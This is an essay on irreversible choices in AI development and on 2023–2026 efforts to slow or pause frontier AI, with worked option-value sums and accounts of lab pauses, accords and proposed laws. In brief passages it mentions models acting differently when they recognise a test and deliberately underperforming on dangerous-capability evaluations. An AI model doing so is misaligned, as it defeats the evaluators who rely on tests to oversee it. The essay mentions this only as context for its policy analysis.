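In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, as when deciding whether to build on wild land. People can still build later if they wait, but they can't restore the wilderness after building. So if they expect to learn more by waiting, they should build now only if the expected benefits exceed the costs by an extra margin, called the option value.

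Suppose a government is considering an irreversible step with AI, which has a 70% chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 30% chance of bringing a loss of 15:

acting now = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5

The step looks worthwhile. But suppose also that a year of testing would cost 1 and reveal which outcome to expect. The government could then go ahead only if the step was safe:

waiting = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − 1 = 6

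Waiting is worth more than twice as much as acting now, even though acting now would bring a gain on average. Waiting has this advantage because a bad step can't be undone. If the government could reverse a bad step quickly enough to lose only 1 instead of 15, acting now would be worth 6.7, and it would do better to go ahead and learn from the result.

A rival changes the calculation. Let *q* be the probability that the rival takes the step while the government waits, leaving it with −2:

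waiting = (1 − *q*) × 6 + *q* × (−2) = 6 − 8*q*

This is better than 2.5 only if *q* is below about 0.44. Two governments in this position would each prefer that both wait. But if each thinks the other is more likely than not to move, competition will push both to rush, although neither has changed its mind about the danger. An agreement that each side could check would help by lowering *q*, even if neither side became less selfish.

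The −2 is based on the assumption that the loser of the race avoids the danger. That may be realistic for a failed product, but a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten everyone, whoever built it. The table compares the two cases and repeats the calculation for a loss of 30. If everyone bears the loss, a government that waits while its rival moves gets −2 if the step is safe and the full loss if it is not.

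| Loss if the step goes wrong | Who bears it | Acting now | Waiting | Waiting is better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Whoever takes the step | 2.5 | 6 − 8*q* | *q* is below 0.44 |
| 15 | Everyone | 2.5 | 6 − 11.9*q* | *q* is below 0.29 |
| 30 | Whoever takes the step | −2 | 6 − 8*q* | *q* is below 1 |
| 30 | Everyone | −2 | 6 − 16.4*q* | *q* is below 0.49 |

Governments are more tempted to rush when the danger is shared, because holding back no longer protects the government that does it. Persuading both sides that the danger is greater still helps, but much less than it would if the danger fell only on the government that rushed. Governments that fear a common catastrophe therefore have the least reason to hold back alone and would gain the most from a verifiable agreement.

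The example assumes that a year of testing reveals the truth, which favours waiting. Developers cannot yet count on that, because a model may behave well when it recognises that it is being tested. If the government learned nothing during the year, waiting would be worth only 1.5, so a delay is worthwhile only if people use it to learn something.

### Released models, dependence and lost skills

Publishing a trained AI model is hard to reverse. A model is a file of numbers, called its weights. A company that keeps the file on its own computers can withdraw the model overnight. If it publishes the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, anyone can keep a copy, and nobody can recall them all. Amodei proposes giving government the power to reverse a release, which would work if the company had kept the weights to itself but not if it had published them. Old models matter less as better ones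 appear and defences improve, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2027 could still do so in 2037. Keeping every strong model secret is also dangerous because it leaves the most powerful technology with a few companies and governments.

Gradual dependence on AI may be hard to reverse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to those that hand more decisions to AI. They also expect people to stop training for a job once they think AI will take it over, possibly years before it can. An employer could at first reverse course by rehiring, but after a generation in which nobody learned the work, there would be few people to hire.

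Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to calculate how much skill people would lose. Their model follows human capability, *H*, and delegation, *D*, the share of tasks that people leave to AI. Both run from 0 to 1:

rate of change of *H* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The first term represents learning, which requires practice and is slow for people who know very little. The second represents forgetting. The constants α and β set the speeds of these two processes, and ε is a small constant that lets people start learning from nothing. People in the model delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate. In simulations, they keep more than 80% of their capability when AI's ability is below 0.80 on the same scale, but only about 16% once it reaches 0.90. A slightly better AI can therefore leave people far less capable, which is the paradox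 in the paper's title.

Parts of this model are based on data. Students who had practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than other students in an exam without it. Experienced doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to find growths in the colon detected 21% fewer when they worked without it. Park and colleagues used results like these to set the forgetting rates. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, but they measured delegation by internet use, and scores may have fallen for other reasons. They acknowledge that the evidence supports the forgetting rates but not the sudden threshold or the trap that people cannot recover from.

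The trap depends heavily on ε. Park and colleagues set it at 0.01, so people who have lost a skill entirely start relearning it about 25 times more slowly than people who still have half of it. At 0.25, they would start only 1.5 times more slowly, and recovery would take about a third as long. A society that kept its textbooks, training colleges and some working experts would probably be closer to the higher value. Practice also protects skill. Students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers did as well in the exam as those who had no AI. The evidence so far suggests that the loss is hard to undo but that people can largely prevent it.

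### Power and permanent institutions

Political power may be much harder to win back than a skill. Rulers need people to pay taxes and carry out orders, which gives them some influence even in a dictatorship. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of governments funded by oil, which tend to listen less to their citizens because they need less from them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies that used machines as police would need its citizens even less.

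Oil money has not made governments permanent. The Shah of Iran had plenty of it in 1979 but fell when his army declared itself neutral. An army of machines might not be able to choose neutrality, so a government that relied on one could be harder to remove. Amodei sees AI's power and speed as a "perfect storm for a surprise seizure of power", and most of the protections he wants, such as making autonomous weapons answer to courts and legislatures, would have to be in place before anyone attempted one.

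Even a secure dictator dies, and successors often change course. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes death as a natural limit on how long any set of values or power structure lasts. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI could remove this limit. Computers can copy information and correct errors in the copies, so an AI's values need not drift as human values do. A group could, for example, give an AGI a constitution and the power to enforce it, and store copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident destroys them all. As its successors learn and change, the original could check that they still follow the constitution. Forethought compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on what the American constitution means. If such an institution also held most of the world's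 economic and military power, nobody outside could overthrow it, and Finnveden and colleagues think it could last for millions or even trillions of years.

The argument that such an institution is physically possible is strong, but the people who want it would have to align the AGI with their constitution almost perfectly, which no laboratory can do today. If they failed, their values would not last, though the AGI's might. They would also need to have no serious rivals. And an exact copy of a text does not settle what it means in a new situation. Even a faithful copy of Madison would have to rule on machines that Madison never imagined, and two such copies that had learned different things might disagree. Finnveden and colleagues have shown that AGI could remove some of the oldest obstacles to permanent rule, but there is hardly any evidence on how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

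### Opportunities that close early

In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that solving alignment would not be enough to deal with all these worries, because some opportunities will close before a well-aligned superintelligence could help. They accept that other problems can be left to it. For example, there is little point in spending decades searching for new drugs if AI will soon do it in weeks.

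The clearest case is that someone could use a moderately capable AI to take over a country or a company. They would then control any superintelligence built there, and no one else could ask it to restore the balance of power. Many preparations are also slow for reasons that AI would not change. Countries take years to negotiate treaties. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in their posts for years, so those in power when an intelligence explosion starts may remain in power throughout it.

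MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect early rules to set precedents. Governments are now debating norms for autonomous weapons, and may make new agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last major space treaty has lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, but for most of that time few countries could do anything in space that would have tested it. The treaty is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and a precedent may last only until a strong country has a good reason to break it.

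MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an agreement that rivals can reach only while neither knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China could each promise that, if it won, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might gain from that promise today, but a country that had already won would have little reason to make it. The promise would be hard to enforce because nobody else could punish the winner. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI might one day enforce such treaties, but by then the rivals may already know who is ahead.

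### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because they depend on them. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies have to hire people and sell them things they want. People also influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate influence, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

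If AI did most of the work, this pressure would weaken everywhere at once, and attempts to protect people in one area could expose them in another. Suppose a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income. People would then rely on the government instead of employers, and the government would no longer depend on them. The companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford food. Kulveit and colleagues consider this loss of influence "effectively irreversible" and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. Making each AI obey its owner would not be enough, because each owner could still gain by replacing people.

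Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in this story hardly fight back. Its feedback loops only make things worse, but history has many examples of feedback in the other direction. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union has strong protections for workers and China's government keeps tight control of its AI companies. He therefore thinks a worldwide and permanent loss of influence is unlikely. He also thinks the mere expectation of superintelligence could provoke a reaction, the "social singularity" of his title, strong enough to change how AI develops before superintelligence arrives.

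Jedlička is surely right that many people would resist, but his examples leave it doubtful that they would succeed. The machine-breakers lost. The screenwriters had more power because studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of dependence to disappear. Resistance is therefore a better reason for confidence about the next few years than about the longer run. Differences between countries help only if the cautious ones can stay cautious while their rivals give AI more power. Jedlička accepts that people could still lose control permanently, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. He also warns against assuming that societies will always recover from dangerous technologies because they have so far.

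Neither side has much direct evidence. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for more than a century, through electrification and the spread of computers. This suggests that earlier machines did not make people unnecessary, and Kulveit and colleagues agree. If AI is different, labour's share should begin a lasting fall, and governments should become less responsive to voters as it falls.

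### Technologies that people have restrained

People have sometimes given up a technology after industries had come to depend on it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of CFCs, and they have since ended almost all of it. The damage is taking longer to undo, and scientists do not expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until around 2066.

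In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined genes from different species. They agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year, and then resumed the work. American authorities relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. The biologists' approach fits the option-value argument, because they lost little by delaying, learned that the danger was smaller than they had feared, and went ahead.

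South Africa even gave up its nuclear weapons, dismantling all six of its bombs around 1990. These cases count against Vinge's view that forbidding an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first. But conditions favoured restraint. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, the biologists lost little by waiting a few months, and the threats that had led South Africa to build its bombs were receding. Nobody gained a decisive advantage by moving first. Companies and governments expect AI to bring them very large commercial and military gains, so the larger nuclear powers may be a closer parallel. Those powers have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but they have kept them.

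### When caution becomes permanent

A restriction can also outlast the reasons for it. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because sonic booms disturbed people below. The rule limited speed instead of noise, so engineers had little reason to design a quieter supersonic airliner. It stood for half a century before President Trump ordered regulators to lift it in 2025.

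The earlier example can include this risk. Suppose the government has no rival, but there is a probability *p* that a pause never ends, so that it pays the cost of waiting and never gets the benefit:

waiting = (1 − *p*) × 6 + *p* × (−1) = 6 − 7*p*

If *p* is above 0.5, acting now is better. People who expect AI to cure diseases would also count the patients who died during the delay as a harm of waiting, which would lower that threshold.

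The power needed to enforce a pause could do more lasting harm than the pause itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that surveillance can help governments find terrorists but also dissidents. They add that countries might create a global government to manage the dangers of rapid progress, which could last an extremely long time if it had no competitors and AI protected its constitution. Treaties enforced by machines might continue even after every party regretted them. Amodei limits his proposed blocking power to four risks and asks for safeguards against political favouritism, which suggests he sees a milder version of the same danger.

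Collingridge's advice also applies to a pause, which should be easy to correct. Legislators could give it an expiry date, say in advance what evidence would end it, and divide the power to enforce it. But rivals hold back only if they trust each other to keep waiting, and they have less reason to trust a pause that a government can easily end. An expiry date would therefore make each rival more likely to stop waiting first, even though it protects people from permanent control.

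## Attempts to slow AI development, 2023 to 2026

Campaigners have asked for slower AI development since 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their own work. These attempts are the most direct evidence on whether people can still change the course of AI. No group of AI developers has ever paused together, so nobody knows whether rivals would keep an agreement to pause.

### Three open letters

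In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government ordered one.

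That May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It was easy to sign because it included no specific commitments. Altman and two colleagues went further in a note that month, described in Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*. They suggested that companies might agree to limit how fast AI's capabilities grow. They also thought that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. In November 2023, at a summit in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm but did not agree to limit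 its development.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. No country adopted such a ban. The closest to one is a bill that Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. According to ASCII.jp's *「AIが全人類を死なせる可能性」Anthropicの研究者から警告相次ぐ* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and halt work on advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety standards.

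The letters made it respectable for politicians to discuss the risk, but there is little sign that they changed how fast any company worked. The 2023 letter called for a pause that others could verify, but did not explain how, so a company that wanted to comply would have had to trust its rivals to pause too.

### September 2026

OpenAI slowed some of its work in August 2026 because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable of extremely dangerous hacking. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Sanders had written to the heads of the leading companies a week before, asking them to stop, but OpenAI did not give his letter as a reason. The Insider's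 *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами* reports that the company would not say when normal work would resume. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September anyway. Moments earlier, according to a Reuters account in Cyprus Mail, it had admitted that it was less and less able to control or monitor its systems.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had helped to train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" and wanted laboratories to coordinate. He wrote that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" (Nairametrics, *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). About 100 million people saw his posts. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no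 plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Three days after the resignation, news came out that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026).

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. By pacing, he means deliberately limiting how fast AI's capabilities advance, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei proposes three steps:

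1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems and training, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it does what it promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as both sides can check compliance.

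Anthropic committed only to the first step. It promised evaluators desks, badges and company computers, and said it could remove sensitive details from their reports but not findings it disliked. *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (Infobae, 2026) points out that this lets outsiders monitor Anthropic without slowing it down. The second step might require the American government to exempt the companies from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. For the third, Amodei suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT agreements that limited nuclear missiles, but thought it was barely possible.

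Rival chief executives quickly backed Amodei. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Hassabis expressed support, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". But neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan (Outlook India, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

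Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia thought that market forces would keep AI safe without a slowdown. Zuckerberg argued that companies face heavy liability if their models cause harm, and that customers will prefer AI they can trust. He said Meta had delayed its own Muse models over safety and security concerns without any agreement requiring it. Huang's advice was to "run as fast as you can" and stop if a product seems out of control (Mint, *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*). This reasoning suits ordinary product safety but applies poorly to catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of liability stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company is worth.

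Other critics accepted that AI should slow down but did not want the companies to decide how. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, welcomed outside evaluators but opposed limits that the leading laboratories negotiate among themselves. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026).

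President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei's essay, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He accepted that some regulation was needed but later called the alarm a "hoax" and said that any slowdown would help China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote that the proposal was meant to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", as Alberto reports in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. At about the same time, President Xi Jinping proposed a global pact on governing AI at a summit in New Delhi, according to Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*. Beijing therefore seems to object less to rules than to a slowdown on American terms. Amodei's plan gives it grounds to object, since he wants to negotiate with China while denying it advanced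 chips.

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of checks that each company promised. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and poor alignment, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the problems get fixed.

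Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, although it allows that laws might follow. Business Standard notes in *US AI accord* that the accord also does not appoint a common auditor or say how to test a model. It does not limit the pace of development. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Still, Zuckerberg and Huang committed to outside audits under the accord within weeks of arguing that the market was enough. The companies evidently found it much easier to accept outside checks on their safety work than to agree to slow down.

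### Why Amodei changed his mind

In his January essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September he thought slower progress was necessary, though he still believed that the 2023 pause letter had made little sense, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or hacking. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study and try to correct. He thinks that spending one or two extra years on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

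This option-value argument is convincing for alignment research but less so for institutions. Training evaluators, designing ways to check an agreement and building trust between governments are all slow, and none of them required better models. Six months in 2023 would not have been enough for them either, but a serious start then would have left less to do in 2026.

Amodei still rejects a full pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he calls it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not say why he believes companies can do this safely, or whether he would welcome a pause that included everyone. Such a pause would remove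 the objection about authoritarian states but leave the other two.

### From promises to rules

Anthropic gave six people from METR employee-like access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI made agreements with four outside groups the next month. Thezvi thinks neither company has fully kept its promise, because both still withhold information to protect their trade secrets. Inside access has still produced useful evidence, including METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed.

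OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (A Moveable Feed, 2026) discusses this decision. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only about a month for a better model.

Amodei's November essay argues that voluntary steps are not enough and proposes five principles for American law. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Mynavi News sets them out in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026):

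- Companies would have to assess the risks of a model before they start training it and before they use it internally, as well as before release, and to disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or licensed auditors would test models, and the authorities could block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
- Every company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help to improve the next generation for its first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend this period.
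- The authorities could stop a company from training or using a model above a given level of capability until its safeguards met the standard for that level.

The waiting period is the most novel idea. Amodei compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction, and wants it to give people time to study a model before that model helps build another. It would also limit how often AI could improve itself, since a company could complete at most six rounds of improvement a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. Such a law would rule out the runaway growth that Ord analysed, because the rounds could not keep getting shorter, but each round could still bring a large gain. A company might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none large enough to count as a new generation, so the rule depends on how the regulator defines that term.

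Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which allows up to 26 rounds a year. The wait makes little difference while training a large model takes months. If a round now lasts three months, two weeks would lengthen it by at most 15%. During the wait, Anthropic may still use the new model for safety and security work.

Giving officials the power to stop a model also creates a danger. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Amodei's answer is to require clear procedures, let states pass stricter laws and leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. These measures would protect against a lax regulator better than against an overbearing one.

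OpenAI replied the same day, saying that society needs limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind careless ones. UA.News points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) that they did not say what government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

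One obstacle to a coordinated slowdown has been the risk of lawsuits under existing law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to stop their companies from discussing limits with rivals.

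State laws deal mostly with disclosure. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws could help regulators notice danger, but they do not limit how fast developers can advance AI.

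International efforts have gone no further. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising outside tests "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the agreement contains no deadlines or common limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to create, within a year, a global framework for managing AI's risks. The United States and China have at least set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

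### How much has anything slowed?

Companies have given up some time and money. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Brockman says the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could secure its systems (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

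Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, from November until at least January. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, which makes it better evidence of deliberate restraint than OpenAI's pause in August.

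If the six-week delay stopped all progress at Anthropic, its models' time horizons would end up roughly 20% shorter than without the delay, assuming they would otherwise have doubled every 131 days. With a doubling time of 89 days, they would be roughly 28% shorter. The real effect is probably smaller, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research. Gene Munster, an investor, had predicted that the industry would slow from "200 mph" to no lower than 195. Six weeks is about 12% of a year, so a complete halt of that length would reduce the year's average speed to about 177, though only at one company.

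Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is substantial compared with Anthropic's lead, but only 6–12% of the one or two years that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

Nobody has yet measured an industry-wide slowdown. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. In early November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had also kept releasing advanced models after calling for restraint. Releases are an imperfect guide, because companies finish much of the work on a model long before its launch. METR found rapid progress in its autumn measurements, but these came too early to reflect Anthropic's delay. The evidence so far shows that a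 company can change its own course when its leaders accept the drawbacks, but not that its restraint slows other companies.

### What a verified pause would need

In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that for a pause to work, several well-funded laboratories near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions. It said it expected to join such a pause if others did so verifiably. American companies now agree on some of the checks a pause would need, but no Chinese laboratory has joined them, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has offered to limit its own companies.

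The participants would then need to detect whether anyone was training a large model and verify that everyone who had promised to stop had done so. Anthropic thinks even detection is much harder than in nuclear arms control. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and it uses general-purpose chips that could also be used to serve customers. Embedded evaluators can help verify what a willing company does, but they can't find a secret project at a company or government that hasn't let them in. Countries have solved similar problems before, as in the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but building the necessary methods and trust took decades.

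Even a good system of detection might not deter cheating, because a laboratory that secretly carried on could take the lead while its rivals waited. Suppose that a cheat keeps the gain if nobody notices and pays a penalty if someone does. Cheating then pays when:

(1 − chance of detection) × gain > chance of detection × penalty

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty, a better than even chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain is ten times the penalty, inspectors have to catch more than 91% of cheats. A company or country that expected superintelligence to bring it a decisive advantage would see the gain as far larger than any fine. To deter it, inspectors would need to catch nearly every cheat, or the penalty would have to be something like losing access to advanced chips.

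A pause also needs rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides, and the main proposals differ greatly on these.

| Proposal | What it would stop | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | Laboratories, or governments if they did not agree |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Superintelligence, until there is scientific agreement and public support | Not stated |
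| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced AI until standards exist | Congress and a new federal regulator |
| White House accord, 2026 | Nothing automatically | Each company |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Models whose safeguards do not match their abilities | A public authority |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Progress past a threshold without adequate safeguards | Not stated |

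A trigger based on capability needs a measure that everyone accepts. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of about 4, and lower is better. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, but OpenAI's Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, so their figures are hard to compare. It may also miss abilities that a model gains from reinforcement learning, which can teach it to hack without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. Tests of dangerous abilities are closer to what regulators care about, but a model might recognise such a test and deliberately do badly.

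A company that pauses alone avoids nearly all these difficulties, but Anthropic pointed out in its report that pausing alone would achieve much less, because another company would take the lead. Anthropic now faces a small version of that choice. It has said it will extend its delay if its safety and security work is not good enough by January, when it will also know how far its rivals have moved ahead.

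## How the sense of a decisive moment arises, and how often it has been wrong

In 2026, many of the people debating whether to slow AI agreed that the next few years would be unusually important. People have often thought this about their own time, and have often been wrong. How a belief arose can't settle whether it is true, but few people can check the evidence on AI themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust those who warn them.

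### Recognising a critical juncture

Political scientists were using the term "critical juncture" long before anyone applied it to AI. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define one as a fairly short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect some outcome than they are before or after. The period has to be short relative to how long its effects last, so a decade can qualify if its effects last a century. Karnofsky's critical century therefore fits the definition only if its effects last for many centuries.

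Anyone who calls a moment a critical juncture also has to say what it is critical for. A crisis might transform a country's political parties without affecting whether the country remains a democracy. Similarly, 2026 could be a critical juncture for American AI law but not for human survival.

Capoccia and Kelemen distinguish critical junctures from tipping points, where a cause that has been building for a long time finally passes a threshold. The outcome becomes steadily more likely as the cause builds, and there is no short period when choices matter much more than usual. Someone who thinks cheaper computing will bring superintelligence whatever anyone does is describing a tipping point, even if they expect it next year. Rapid progress in AI is therefore not enough to show that the world is at a critical juncture, because people must also still be able to change the result.

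A critical juncture can end without change. Capoccia studied European democracies between the world wars, including some that survived with the help of decisions their leaders made. A historian who looked only at the democracies that collapsed would miss those cases and misjudge which decisions mattered. Judgments about AI warnings could be biased in the same way. If governments respond to a danger and nothing terrible happens, people may later call the warning a false alarm.

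Scholars usually identify critical junctures afterwards, by tracing a lasting change back to its origin. Capoccia writes in the chapter *Critical Junctures* that the various definitions of the term all concern events in the distant past. The political scientist Sidney Tarrow tried to recognise a critical juncture as it happened, telling a colleague on the morning of 11 September 2001 that the world had changed that day. In *The World Changed Today!* (2017), he still thinks so, but admits that he was reacting to the horror of the attacks and could not have predicted the legal changes that followed.

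In *Detecting Critical Junctures as They Unfold*, Callen, Levy and colleagues (2026) look for junctures in newspapers instead. They trained a language model to detect uncertainty about institutions and applied it to nearly 12 million articles published in The Times of London between 1800 and 2019. Their index gave an earlier signal of the First World War than other measures of risk. By this measure, uncertainty in the United States and Britain is now as high as in the early 1940s. But the index is based on what people wrote at the time, so it could also rise because journalists were needlessly worried. It also covers institutions in general, not AI.

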